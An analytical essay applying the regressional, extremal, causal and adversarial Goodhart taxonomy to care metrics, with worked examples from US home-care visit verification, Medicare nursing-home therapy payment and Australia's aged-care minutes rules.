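# How care metrics fail as targets: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in visit minutes, adherence, fall counts and satisfaction scores

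## What do care metrics measure, and in what four ways can they fail?

Care metrics are numbers that payers, inspectors and managers use to judge the help that older, ill and disabled people receive at home or in residential care. Good care is hard to observe because it happens in private, its results can take months to show, and two people with the same illness may want different things from it. The people who pay for care or are accountable for it therefore measure things that are easier to observe, such as how long a worker stayed, whether the person had medicine in the house, how often the person fell, and how satisfied the person said they were. Each of these measures is a metric, or proxy, for a goal such as safety, health, independence or a life the person values.

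A metric can stand in for its goal tolerably for years while nobody acts on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a metric tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody works to improve the metric. The law covers several different failures, and sometimes nobody is at fault. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four causes: noise in the metric, scores outside the familiar range, an intervention that breaks the link between metric and goal, and other people with goals of their own.

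### Four numbers and what hangs on them

Visit minutes count the time paid carers spend with a person. According to *Electronic Visit Verification*, a page by the insurer CareSource, American home care workers log in when they arrive and out when they leave, using a smartphone, a GPS-enabled tablet or a landline. Federal law obliges states to require such a system for home visits under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The federal page, also titled *Electronic Visit Verification*, gives deadlines of January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health services. A state that misses them without a good excuse faces cuts of up to 1% in its federal match. According to the Washington State Health Care Authority, each record must include the type of service, the person receiving it, the date, the place, the worker, and the visit's start and end times, but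 none of these items covers what the visit did for the person.

In Australia, residential homes must together average 215 minutes of direct care per resident per day, at least 44 of them from a registered nurse, under the rules in *Care minutes* (2025), the Australian Department of Health's guide for providers. Each home also has its own target based on its residents' needs. The requirement follows a royal commission that found routine care often fell short in the most basic things and recommended a minimum staff time. Each home reports its own figures every quarter from the hours of eligible staff, who are registered nurses, enrolled nurses (who work under a registered nurse's supervision) and personal care workers or nursing assistants. Hours from physiotherapists and lifestyle officers, who run activities, don't count. Some of the counted time is spent away from the resident, according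 to the department's public information page *Care minutes in aged care homes* (2025).

For most homes in metropolitan areas, funding from April 2026 depends under the guide on the care minutes they delivered in the last quarter of 2025, and a home below its target does not get the full amount. The minutes also affect a home's public star rating. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to Star Ratings staffing rating* (2025), the Staffing rating shows whether a home has met or exceeded both its total target and its registered-nurse target.

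Adherence is how closely a person follows a treatment or care plan. For medicines, a common metric is the proportion of days covered (PDC), the share of days in a period on which pharmacy records show that the person had the medicine available. Somebody who collects 150 days' supply over 180 days scores about 83%. The pharmacy creates these records when it dispenses the medicine, so the care service doesn't have to record anything, but the records don't show whether the person takes the tablets. For care plans, the metric is cruder, usually the share of planned tasks that the worker ticks off. The goal in both cases is better health. Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, bases part of a drug plan's star rating on the share of members who reach a PDC of 80%.

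A fall count is the number of falls that staff record over a period, or the share of residents who had one. It is used as a measure of safety. The person who records a fall is often the one who was on duty when it happened, and may have a reason not to report it because inspectors read the count. Medicare publishes the share of long-stay residents in each American nursing home who had a fall with a major injury, and it takes the figure from assessments that the home itself fills in.

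Satisfaction scores come from surveys in which the person receiving care, or a relative, answers questions about the service. A survey firm or the provider then calculates the average score or the share of respondents who gave the top mark. Of the four metrics, this one comes closest to measuring the goal, because the person can judge whether the care was worth having. Medicare publishes such results for home health agencies, and payers can write them into contracts and bonuses.

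### One visit and the people around it

In an invented example, a care worker logs in at 8.02 a.m. at the flat of a woman of 84 with heart failure and a bad hip. The worker helps her wash, hands her the morning tablets, makes breakfast and logs out at 8.31. Each of the four metrics captures part of this visit. The log shows 29 of the 30 minutes that the state's Medicaid programme authorised. The tablets came from a supply that the pharmacy dispensed last week, so the adherence metric counts the day as covered even if she did not swallow them. The fall count does not rise, either because she did not fall or because nobody recorded a fall. In the spring a survey firm will ask her what she thinks of the agency.

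The principal is whoever chooses the metric and acts on it, here the state programme. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "regulator". The optimiser is whoever works to raise the score, here the agency and the worker. The woman receiving care has her own goals. She may prefer to spend ten minutes doing up her buttons herself and skip the full wash.

One organisation can be both a principal and an optimiser. The agency is an optimiser when it deals with the state and a principal when it deals with its workers, whose rounds it can plan from the same log. The state is a principal towards the agency, but it is also an optimiser towards the federal government, which can cut the state's funding if it lacks a verification system. The same act can fall under a different kind of failure depending on the role of whoever did it.

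### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that central banks began to use monetary targets in the early 1970s. Each bank picked the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He writes that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

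Others took Goodhart's law more seriously than he did. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical paper, traces the law's wording through Keith Hoskin in 1996 to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives her version as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appeared in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on audit in British universities.

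The shorter form leaves out that Goodhart's sentence is about the collapse of a relationship between two quantities. The metric may still be accurate as a record. For example, an agency's log can have every visit minute right but no longer indicate anything about the care.

Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, arguably came first. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors. These two harms can occur separately. A care worker who logs out from the car park ten minutes after leaving a visit corrupts the indicator. If the worker instead stays the extra ten minutes, doing nothing useful, and reaches the next client late, the record is accurate but the care is distorted.

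### Selection and intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant start with a system that can be in many states. Each state s has a goal value, G(s), and a metric value, M(s). The principal cannot see G, so it sets a threshold c on the metric and admits only the states where M(s) ≥ c. In care, the states might be home-care agencies, the principal a council, and c the score below which the council will not renew a contract.

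Selection means picking out cases that already score well, without changing them. Intervention means acting to change a score or one of its causes. A council selects when it renews contracts with the agencies whose visits run longest, and intervenes when it orders every agency to add ten minutes to each visit.

Both councils may start from the same data, in which long visits go with good outcomes. The council that selects agencies needs that correlation to hold among the agencies in the data, while the council that orders long visits needs the visits to cause the good outcomes. Suppose that well-run agencies both schedule long visits and hire good staff, and that the staff cause the good outcomes. Selecting agencies with long visits then also brings in good staff, but ordering agencies to lengthen their visits does not.

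The four kinds rest on this distinction. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, causal effects need an intervention by the principal, and adversarial effects need a second party who can select or intervene. MIRI's *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, illustrates all four with height and basketball. Height goes with skill at basketball, yet the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good (regressional). The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Somebody who takes up basketball to grow taller has the causation backwards (causal). Aspiring professionals lie about their height (adversarial). The division is more a classification than a theory, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* notes that it does not fully formalise the problem.

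### Regressional: choosing luck along with quality

The simplest model is

M = G + noise

where the noise comes from a normal distribution. Anyone who picks out high values of M picks partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so the goal falls short of the score, and predictably so. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four because nobody can avoid it: any inexact metric has it.

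Under normal errors one can work out how far short the goal will fall. Let true quality across agencies have variance T (the square of its spread, or standard deviation), and let the noise be independent of quality, with an average of zero and variance N. Among agencies with a given score, average true quality then lies on a straight line, and the slope of that line is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. All that G and M have in common is G, so the covariance is T. The variance of M is T + N. The slope is therefore T / (T + N), and this fraction is the reliability of the metric: the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (none). Since the line passes through the average,

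expected goal = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

In a hypothetical example, true quality varies between agencies with a standard deviation of 4 points on a satisfaction scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6 because each agency surveys only a few dozen clients. Reliability is 16 / (16 + 36), or about 0.31. If an agency scores 13 points above average, the best estimate is that its true quality is about 4 points above average and the other 9 points are luck. There is still roughly one chance in nine that the agency is below average, because the true value varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of about 3.3.

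Suppose the payer gives this agency a prize and surveys its clients again next year. The agency's expected score is now 4 above average, down from 13. A payer who does not know the formula may well conclude that the prize made the agency complacent, even though the agency has not changed.

If all agencies' scores are equally reliable, the highest scorer is still the best bet, and the only harm is that its true lead is probably smaller than its score suggests. If reliability differs, the ranking itself can be wrong. Add to the example a large agency with many more survey returns, so that its noise has a standard deviation of 2 and its reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. It scores 8 points above the average, so its expected true lead is 6.4 points. That is more than the small agency's 4, even though the large agency scored 5 points lower. This problem is constant in league tables that mix large and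 small providers. More returns from the small ones would help, because four times as many independent answers would halve the standard deviation of the noise.

Manheim and Garrabrant allow the noise an average other than zero. A bias of that sort, equal for all, moves every score by the same amount and leaves the gaps between agencies alone. Harder to spot is noise that has a cause. In the case that they call an ignored additional cause, the metric depends on the goal and also on some X that the principal has left out:

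Metric ~ normal(X + Goal, σ²)

For fall counts, X could be how frail the residents were when they moved in. A payer who selects homes with few falls then selects partly for careful staff and partly for sturdy residents. This is a mistake about causes, but while the payer only selects homes, it adds noise and worsens the regressional effect. If X is distributed differently from the error the payer allowed for, the effect is extremal. The mistake becomes causal Goodhart only when somebody intervenes.

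### Extremal: scores outside the familiar range

Regressional effects shrink as measurement improves, but extremal effects may not, even if the metric is measured exactly, because the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is model insufficiency, in which the principal learns the relationship from a limited range of cases and uses a simplified version that is good enough within that range. In the paper's notation, M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′(s) is the error introduced by the simplification. Selection then moves the system towards states where that error is large.

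As an invented example, suppose that t minutes of visits per day give a person a true benefit of t − t²/400 points, and that a payer has data only from people who get between 20 and 60 minutes. The benefit is 19 points at 20 minutes and 51 at 60. The straight line through those two values, 3 + 0.8t, is never more than one point out between them, so no reasonable analyst would object to it. But at 200 minutes the line predicts 163 points and the person gets 100. Beyond 200 the true benefit declines as visits fill up the person's day, while the line keeps rising. At 300 minutes it predicts 243 points and the person gets 75. The relationship between minutes and benefit never changed, but the payer had data only from a range where it is almost straight.

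The other is a change in regime, where the rule does change. The paper's model has a breakpoint a:

G = M + x, when M ≤ a
G = M + y, when M > a

An analyst may know the relationship perfectly below the threshold a and have no idea what happens above it. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. A satisfaction scale that stops at ten has a similar defect, since pleased and delighted people both tick ten. In another example, the relationship itself changes, because wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Fall counts could behave like this. A home that goes from six falls a month to three may have fixed the lighting and reviewed residents' sleeping tablets. A home that records none for a year may have residents who hardly leave their chairs, in which case the count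 no longer has much to do with how safely people walk.

### Causal: the principal's own hand

A metric can also fail when the principal acts to raise it and the goal does not change as expected. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases, according to where the principal intervenes.

An intervention can act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose staff skill drives both satisfaction and safety, with an independent error on each. If skill and the two errors have equal variance, satisfaction and safety have a correlation of 0.5. The payer then trains every worker in the region to the same high standard. Satisfaction and safety both rise, but skill no longer differs between agencies. Any remaining differences in satisfaction come from the errors alone, so satisfaction no longer correlates with safety. If the payer keeps awarding contracts by satisfaction score, its choices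 will be random with respect to safety. The paper adds that the overall outcome need not be worse than before.

The intervention can also change an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. Ordinarily, people who take their tablets run out and go back for more, which produces a high proportion of days covered (PDC). Suppose a health plan arranges for the pharmacy to post a fresh supply every month whether or not anyone asks. PDC then rises close to 100% for everyone and no longer depends on whether they take the medicine. They may be taking it no more or less often than before.

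The principal can also set the metric directly, which the paper calls metric manipulation. Its example is a teacher who changes students' grades. The students learn nothing from this, and the grades lose some of their value as a measure of learning, or all of it if the teacher changes every grade. A payer does the same when it redefines care minutes to include time it did not count the month before.

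Garrabrant's short definition in the MIRI announcement attributes such failures to confusing correlation with cause, as most people would. The longer paper claims that they can also happen without any wrong belief. Someone who understands wind perfectly can still build so many windmills in one place that the wind there weakens and the old measurements no longer apply. In care, failures from mistaken beliefs seem more likely, since payers seldom know why the agencies with good scores have them. But the payer in the training example was right about skill and still lost a usable metric.

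### Adversarial: somebody else's goals

In adversarial Goodhart, a party with different goals responds to the metric in a way that breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A care agency, for example, has goals its payer does not share, such as a profit margin, an uneventful inspection or a full client list. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the principal, here the payer, has offered an incentive.

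Without an incentive there is adversarial misalignment. The optimiser merely knows what the principal will select on, and arranges matters beforehand. The paper gives a small model, under the name of Campbell's law, in which R marks the regulator and A the agent:

M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A · X

X is the part of the principal's metric, M_R, that is unrelated to the principal's goal. After seeing M_R, the agent chooses a metric, M_A, that multiplies its own goal, G_A, by X. If X has a mean of zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all states and so is useless to the agent. (The paper lets X have any mean, but the zero correlation requires a mean of zero.) When the principal selects for high M_R, however, it favours states where X is high. Within that selected region M_A and G_A are correlated, so the principal's own choice gives the agent what it wanted. In care, X might be hours that count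 as care but do little for anyone. An operator that favours practices that are both profitable and rich in such hours doesn't need to lobby or cheat, because it can wait for the payer to rank homes by minutes.

With an incentive there are cobra effects, after the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The principal adds its metric to what the agent wants:

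agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R

The agent still has its old goal, and this causes the trouble. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the metric that the principal had never observed or that had always been constant. For example, nobody designing a minutes target thinks of job titles as a variable until providers start to rewrite them. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. An agency with a bonus for high satisfaction can decline clients who look likely to complain, which raises its score without changing how it treats anyone.

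Gaming is deliberately raising a score in ways the principal would reject. Misreporting is a wrong record whose motive is unknown, and from outside the two can look alike. The Australian Department of Health checks the care time that homes report. In *Care time reporting assessments*, it commits to referring "deliberate or negligent misreporting" to the regulator, so it does not have to prove whether the misreporting was deliberate. The department's *Care minutes* (2026), the newer edition of the providers' guide, adds a section on the legal requirement to report accurately.

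### One act, two kinds

Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that a teacher who changes grades commits metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, but that the same change is adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom somebody else judges by those grades.

The same increase in reported care minutes can be an adversarial or a causal failure, depending on who brings it about. A home with a target of 215 minutes per resident per day might deliver 207, while its lifestyle officers spend another 10 on music, outings and conversation. If those 10 minutes start to count, the home reports 217 and passes, though nothing has changed for residents. The failure is adversarial, a normal cobra effect, if the provider gets the minutes counted by giving the lifestyle officers a new job title, and causal if the payer adds lifestyle officers to the list of eligible staff.

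Both halves have some counterpart in Australia. In July 2024 ANMF (2024), the nurses' and midwives' union, condemned providers for relabelling lifestyle staff as personal care assistants, or cutting them altogether, to meet the target, which was then 200 minutes. The union's charge isn't backed by a count of homes, but the incentive it describes was real. In January 2025 the department narrowed the definition of a personal care worker to someone who ordinarily spends more than half their time on personal care. One reason it gives is to distinguish these workers from lifestyle coordinators. One-on-one social and emotional support does not help a worker meet the definition, but it counts as care minutes when provided by a worker who already does. Half an hour spent talking with a lonely resident may therefore add to the home's score or not, depending on which staff member does it.

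On the payer's side, by contrast, the registered-nurse requirement rose from 40 minutes to 44 in October 2024. NSWNMA's *How staffing in your aged care facility should look* (2024), a flyer from the union's New South Wales branch, shows that under the October rules enrolled nurses could deliver 10% of the 44, or 4.4 minutes. A home that uses the full allowance therefore needs only 39.6 minutes from registered nurses, slightly less than the 40 required the year before. To the extent that homes meet the higher figure through the allowance, the rise is metric manipulation in the paper's sense. Care need not be worse as a result, since enrolled nurses are trained nurses and residents may do just as well with them.

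Goodhart expected principals to behave like this. He writes that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it. To claim a success, they may change their own behaviour, or hold back when they notice the other side manipulating the result. A payer in that position is no longer a neutral judge of the provider's numbers, because it is optimising the same metric and has the power to rewrite the definition.

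## Do more minutes of care mean better care?

Even minutes that everybody agrees to count may not help the person receiving care. When minutes go up and people do no better, long visits may have been only a sign of well-run services and not the reason people did well (a causal failure), the extra time may have come after the useful part of the visit (extremal), or the provider may have raised the count without giving more care (adversarial). A payer who guesses wrong can do harm, because cutting minutes makes sense if the last ones are useless but is a bad mistake if the provider never delivered them.

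### Home visits and the half-hour

A payer can buy home care by the logged minute or by the booked slot. If it pays by the minute, an agency earns less when a capable worker finishes early and more when a slow one runs over. If it pays by the slot, a worker who leaves a 30-minute visit after 20 minutes can start the next one sooner, and the agency loses nothing. Electronic visit verification lets the payer see these short visits, unless the worker and the client have agreed on a false time. The payer still doesn't know why a visit ended early. The worker may have rushed, or the client may have refused a wash that morning. If the payer docks the agency in both cases, the worker has a reason to talk the client into the wash or to sit in the kitchen until the 30 minutes are up.

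*Quality statement 4*, from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sets a minimum of 30 minutes for home visits to older people. It allows shorter visits for specific tasks or checks if the older person has agreed to them in advance, knows the worker, and receives the visit as part of a wider package of support. The visit must also be long enough to finish the task or to check that the person is safe and well. A visit log can verify the 30 minutes but not the agreement. The 29-minute visit to the woman with heart failure in the earlier example counts as short and had no such agreement, but one more minute in the doorway would have met the 30-minute minimum.

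NICE suggests that services track the share of all visits that last 30 minutes or longer. On its own, that share can rise even when people receive less care. Suppose a man has three half-hour visits a day and a ten-minute check at bedtime, so 75% of his visits last at least 30 minutes. If the agency drops the bedtime check, the figure rises to 100%. NICE removes much of the temptation to do this by also suggesting that services track the share of short visits that were agreed in advance, since an agreed bedtime check counts in the agency's favour. It also suggests measuring whether older people are satisfied with the length of their visits and how they feel about the way workers treat them, neither of which can be measured from visit logs.

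NICE argues for half-hour visits because shorter ones may be rushed, may leave needs unmet and could compromise safety and dignity. Its statement doesn't include an estimate of how much better people do with 30 minutes than with 20. The right length also differs between people, so half an hour can be more than enough for one client and too short for another. NICE notes that somebody with a cognitive impairment, a communication difficulty or sensory loss may need more time, for instance to eat and drink.

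### Therapy at 720 minutes a week

If a payer suddenly stopped paying for extra minutes, the change would help show whether they do any good. Medicare did this on 1 October 2019 for therapy in skilled nursing facilities, the American nursing homes that provide nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

Since 1998 Medicare had paid these facilities a daily rate that depended largely on how much physical, occupational and speech therapy a patient received. The rate rose in steps, including one at 500 minutes over seven days and the highest at 720. Medicare therefore paid more for 720 minutes than for 719, but nothing extra for minutes beyond 720.

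Facilities learned where the payment thresholds were. *Observations on Therapy Utilization Trends*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, reports that the share of patient assessments recording between 720 and 739 minutes of therapy rose from 5% in the 2005 financial year to 33% by 2013. The top band's share of all billed days rose from 44.8% in 2011 to 48.6% in 2012 and over 50% in 2013. Such threshold bunching, an unusual concentration of scores just on the rewarded side of a cut-off, is hard to attribute to patients' needs, since no illness calls for 720 minutes of therapy rather than 700.

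The counting rule may have mattered too. According to that analysis, CMS counted one-to-one therapy in full, halved the minutes of concurrent therapy (when a therapist treats two people at once) and divided group minutes by four. An hour with a group of four therefore produced 15 countable minutes per patient, or 60 in total, the same as an hour with one patient. The rule kept facilities from reaching 720 minutes with less therapist time by treating patients together. It also left them with no gain from group sessions, and hip-fracture patients got hardly any before 2019.

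In *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization*, Rahman, White and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when the steps disappeared. Their data covered 201,084 Medicare patients aged 65 and over who entered a facility after a hip fracture, 147,711 before the change and 53,373 after. They chose hip fractures because these patients are fairly alike and generally need a lot of therapy, so a shift in the kind of patient that facilities admit would distort the results less. They used a regression discontinuity, which fits a smooth curve to the trend over time and measures any sudden jump at the date of the change. They also compared each facility with itself and allowed for the time of year.

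Before October 2019, the distribution of weekly minutes had two sharp spikes, at the 500 and 720 cut-offs, and over 55% of patients received just enough therapy to reach the top band. Afterwards the spikes disappeared and the distribution was bell-shaped, with a peak between 451 and 500 minutes. Total therapy fell by 12.3 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 13.3), or about 13%. One-to-one therapy fell by 15.9 minutes (14.9 to 16.9), while group and concurrent therapy rose by 3.6 minutes (3.4 to 3.8) from almost none.

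Facilities recorded these minutes themselves, so part of the drop could come from less generous recording. But Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that found facilities also cut their therapy staff after the change, which suggests that at least some of the drop was real.

### What the patients lost

If those 12 minutes had been doing much good, patients' results should have worsened without them. The share of patients who returned to hospital from the facility within 40 days changed by 0.31 percentage points (−1.46 to 2.09). Discharge scores for everyday activities, on a 0-to-28 scale where higher means more impaired, changed by 0.04 points (−0.19 to 0.26). The share who stayed longer than 40 days fell by 2.7 percentage points (0.5 to 4.8), but the researchers put little weight on this because the estimate was noisy and discharge records were sparse in the last weeks of the study.

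The evidence on function is much stronger than the evidence on hospital returns. Patients' function scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so even the largest loss in the interval, 0.26 points, is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Nearly 20% of patients returned to hospital before the change, and the interval includes an increase of about two more in every hundred, or roughly a tenth. The cut in therapy therefore probably reduced patients' function very little by the time they left. It is still unclear whether it sent a few more of them back to hospital, or how well they were walking six months later.

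Rahman and colleagues call the outcome a "right-sizing" of therapy, and diminishing returns would explain it well. Patients still received about 81 minutes a day after the change, and the minutes they lost would have been the ones that added least. Removing another 12 minutes might not be as harmless.

Some patients may have benefited from the old payment thresholds. In *Is More Always Better?*, Prusynski, Frogner and colleagues (2023) used 2018 data on 934,677 Medicare patients in 13,949 facilities to study "thresholding", where a patient's therapy exceeds a payment threshold by ten minutes or less. They adjusted for therapy intensity and for patient and facility characteristics. Patients with thresholding were slightly more likely to improve in function (odds ratio 1.07, interval 1.06 to 1.09) and to be discharged home or elsewhere in the community (1.03, interval 1.02 to 1.05). If half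 of all patients would otherwise improve, an odds ratio of 1.07 raises that share to just under 52%. The odds ratio for discharge to the community was highest among patients who received little therapy, at 1.27 (1.18 to 1.35), which would raise a 50% discharge rate to 56%.

The study was observational, so therapists may have found it easier to reach the threshold with patients who were already doing well, and adjustment corrects only for differences that were recorded. Still, the larger effect at low volumes fits diminishing returns and helps reconcile the two studies, since ten extra minutes may matter to somebody who gets little therapy but not to somebody who gets an hour and a half a day. The facility added the minutes for money, but the patient still received them. Medicare clearly lost, because it paid its top rate for minutes that depended more on its own cut-off than on who needed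 therapy.

After October 2019, Medicare's rate depended on patients' illnesses and abilities at admission, which the facility also records, and recorded illness soon rose as well. Among the hip-fracture patients, recorded shortness of breath rose from 11.2% to 17.7%, stroke from 4.1% to 7.1% and heart failure from 14.5% to 17.1%. An index of medical instability rose by 0.1 points (0.07 to 0.13), or 22% of its earlier average. Yet the patients were no older, and they could manage everyday tasks on arrival as well as before.

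Rahman and colleagues consider this consistent with facilities recording more illness to raise their pay, but they had no insurance claims to check it against. More complete recording of real illness would look the same, since a busy nurse had less reason to note a patient's breathlessness when doing so brought in no payment. The researchers anticipated this problem and left recorded illness out of their outcome models. If they had adjusted for it, patients after the change would have looked sicker, which would have made their rate of return to hospital look better than it was.

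### Australia's minutes, before and after they earned money

Australia has moved in the opposite direction. From October 2022 its government gave residential homes extra money to deliver an average of 200 minutes of care per resident per day. A year later this became a legal duty, and in October 2024 the required average rose to 215 minutes. At first, homes received the money whether or not they delivered the minutes. By the end of 2024 only 37.4% of homes met both their total and their registered-nurse targets, according to the Australian Government's *Linking care funding to care minutes delivery in residential aged care*.

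Homes have a financial reason to miss their targets, as the figures in that analysis show. At about A$60 an hour for a care worker, a home with 100 residents that delivers 20 minutes too few per resident per day saves about A$730,000 a year. Among for-profit homes, those that met their total target in every quarter of 2023–24 made a care profit of A$20.23 per resident per day, compared with A$46.72 for those that never met it. Metropolitan homes met their targets less often than the rest, even though hiring is generally harder in the country. When the department asked advisory bodies for legitimate reasons why for-profit homes did worse, they suggested that other homes could draw on income from elsewhere in their organisations and that for-profit homes had to pay payroll tax. The Australian Government found no evidence in the accounts that a lack of care funding explained the difference.

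In April 2026, the Australian Department of Health began linking metropolitan homes' funding to care minutes through a supplement. The supplement is worth up to A$33.41 per resident per day, according to the department's *Care minutes funding changes* (2026). The department took this money out of the homes' basic funding and now pays it back on a sliding scale, two quarters after the homes deliver the minutes. In the department's example, a home with targets of 220 total minutes and 45 from registered nurses delivers 218 and 43, and receives A$30.75.

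Anyone who works through the scale finds some odd incentives. Take a home with a total target of 215 minutes that meets its nurse target in full. If it goes from 85% of its total target to 95%, it adds 21.5 minutes, which cost A$21.50 at A$60 an hour, and its supplement rises by A$22.18, so it roughly breaks even. The last 5%, from 95% to 100%, costs another A$10.75 and brings in A$2.66. A home that cared only about money would stop at 95%. (The legal duty and the public star rating still push it towards 100%.)

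The scale also puts far more weight on total minutes than on nurses' minutes. A home that meets its total target but delivers less than 85% of its nurse target collects A$30.45, while one that meets its nurse target but delivers less than 85% of its total target gets A$2.96. Since nurses cost more than personal care workers, the cheapest way to earn most of the supplement is to add personal care workers, even though the royal commission behind the policy thought the number of registered nurses was particularly important.

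### Did the money work?

The Australian Department of Health's *Care Minutes in Residential Aged Care in April - June 2025* reports that 54% of homes met both targets. The share rose to 65% in October–December, the first quarter in which results affected funding, according to *Care minutes in residential aged care in October - December 2025*. It then slipped to 64% in *Care minutes in residential aged care in January - March 2026*. Homes outside the cities offer a rough comparison, since the same law applies to them but the supplement does not.

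| Homes that met both targets | Metropolitan | Elsewhere (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 54% | about 54% |
| October–December 2025 | 68% | about 60% |
| January–March 2026 | 66% | about 59% |

On these figures, metropolitan homes gained about eight percentage points more than the others by the end of 2025. The supplement may not account for all of that, because metropolitan homes were already catching up before they earned any money for their minutes. In October–December 2024, 33% of them met both targets, against about 45% elsewhere, and they had closed that gap by the middle of 2025. Some of that improvement may have come from hiring ahead of the new rules. The regulator had also begun to act against persistent offenders in December 2024, and accepted legally enforceable promises covering 36 homes.

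The department also revises its figures. Its October–December edition put July–September at just under 60%, but the next edition puts it at about 63%, and October–December at about 67%. In the revised figures, most of the rise since April–June came before the first quarter that counted. The number of homes included has also grown, from 2,446 to 2,560, so the apparent slip in early 2026 may partly reflect which homes were included.

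The share of homes that meet their targets can also change a lot when the amount of care changes only a little. Between April–June and October–December 2025, average care rose from 218.7 to 221.4 minutes per resident per day. Many homes had been just short of their targets, so a small increase was enough to meet them. But homes that were well behind improved too, and the number more than ten minutes short of their total target fell from 311 to 138. Residents in those homes may have noticed the change.

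The definition affects the share even more than the money does. In April–June 2025 the department published a share of 54% with the allowance for enrolled nurses and 39% without it. The allowance added 15 percentage points, more than the rise over the next two quarters.

Homes report all of these minutes themselves. In the 2025 analysis the government judged that the sector was "mostly reporting accurately", though about 10% of its checks over ten months had led a provider to correct and resubmit its data. Now that funding depends on the minutes, it has added an outside audit. Under the Australian Department of Health's *Care Minutes Performance Statement*, each provider must hire a registered company auditor to check its care hours, and the department may recalculate the supplement if the audited figures differ from the earlier ones. The first statements, due on 31 October 2026 for most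 providers, cover care minutes only from January to June 2026, so they exclude the quarter in which the share of compliant homes jumped to 65%.

### What the union alleges

An audit of hours would miss some of what the nurses' union, the ANMF, complains about. *Nurses' union launches aged care review*, by Egan, reports that the union's federal secretary, Annie Butler, alleges that some providers change rosters, cut hours on nights and weekends, alter shift lengths and classifications, and give staff new job titles so that their time counts. The union has also taken one large provider, Opal HealthCare, to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, over how it records mandatory minutes. In a dispute with another provider, Bupa, the union objected to cuts in weekend shifts, which it said Bupa had not explained. It also objected to proposed roles such as "Wellbeing Carer" and "Care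 Companion", which it suspected were a way to manipulate care minutes.

A union made these claims during industrial disputes, and they don't establish how common the practices are. Providers can explain similar changes more innocently. When HelloCare (2023), an aged-care news site, asked the provider Calvary about a restructuring that affected lifestyle, cleaning, catering and laundry staff, Calvary pointed to reforms that hold all providers to a standard, including the upcoming care-minutes requirement. Its personal care workers had longer hours as a result. That statement predates the union's allegations by a year or more and doesn't answer them, but it shows how a manager can see a roster as compliance when a union sees it as manipulation.

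Some of the alleged practices would not show up in the published numbers even if homes reported every hour correctly. A home reports a quarterly average, so its score stays the same if it moves an hour of care from Saturday night to Tuesday morning. If it replaces a lifestyle officer with a personal care worker for the same hours, its score rises. Residents may then get more help with washing and less company, which could leave them better or worse off depending on what they lacked before.

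The department's narrower definition of a personal care worker makes it harder to raise reported minutes by changing job titles, but it also excludes some care that residents do receive. HelloCare (2025) gives the example of a worker who spends 60% of a shift on kitchen duties and other tasks and 40% on personal care. None of that care counts, because it takes up less than half the shift. Homes on the household model depend on workers like this, because they have the same few people cook, clean and help residents so that the place feels like a home. These homes can lose minutes, and now money, for a way of working that their residents may like.

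### When no association appears

In *Long-Term Care Staffing* (2025), a team led by Stephanie Harrison of Flinders University examined over 2,000 Australian homes between January 2023 and March 2024. The share of homes that met their total care-minute target rose from 41% to 53% over that time. The team found no association between care minutes and either residents' experience or measures of quality, according to Flinders University's *Aged care staffing levels on the rise; but is it helping?*. Harrison concludes that the finding challenges the assumption that more staff will automatically improve care, but she still thinks the targets are a positive step.

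More minutes of care can benefit residents even when there is no association between minutes and outcomes in the data. Australia's targets make this more likely because they are higher for homes with frailer residents. For example, residents of one home might need 240 minutes a day and get 240, while residents of another need 190 and get 190. If both groups are equally well looked after and equally content, a chart of minutes against contentment would be flat, even though cutting 30 minutes at either home would harm its residents. An analysis that doesn't fully adjust for need will tend to miss this benefit.

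Noise is a weaker explanation, because it could hide a small benefit but is unlikely to hide a large one. If minutes have a reliability of 0.8 and a home's experience score only 0.3, random error roughly halves the correlation between them, so a true correlation of 0.2 would look like 0.1. With 2,000 homes, a correlation of 0.1 would still be clearly distinguishable from zero. However, the university's announcement gives no estimates or intervals, so readers can't tell how large a benefit the data exclude.

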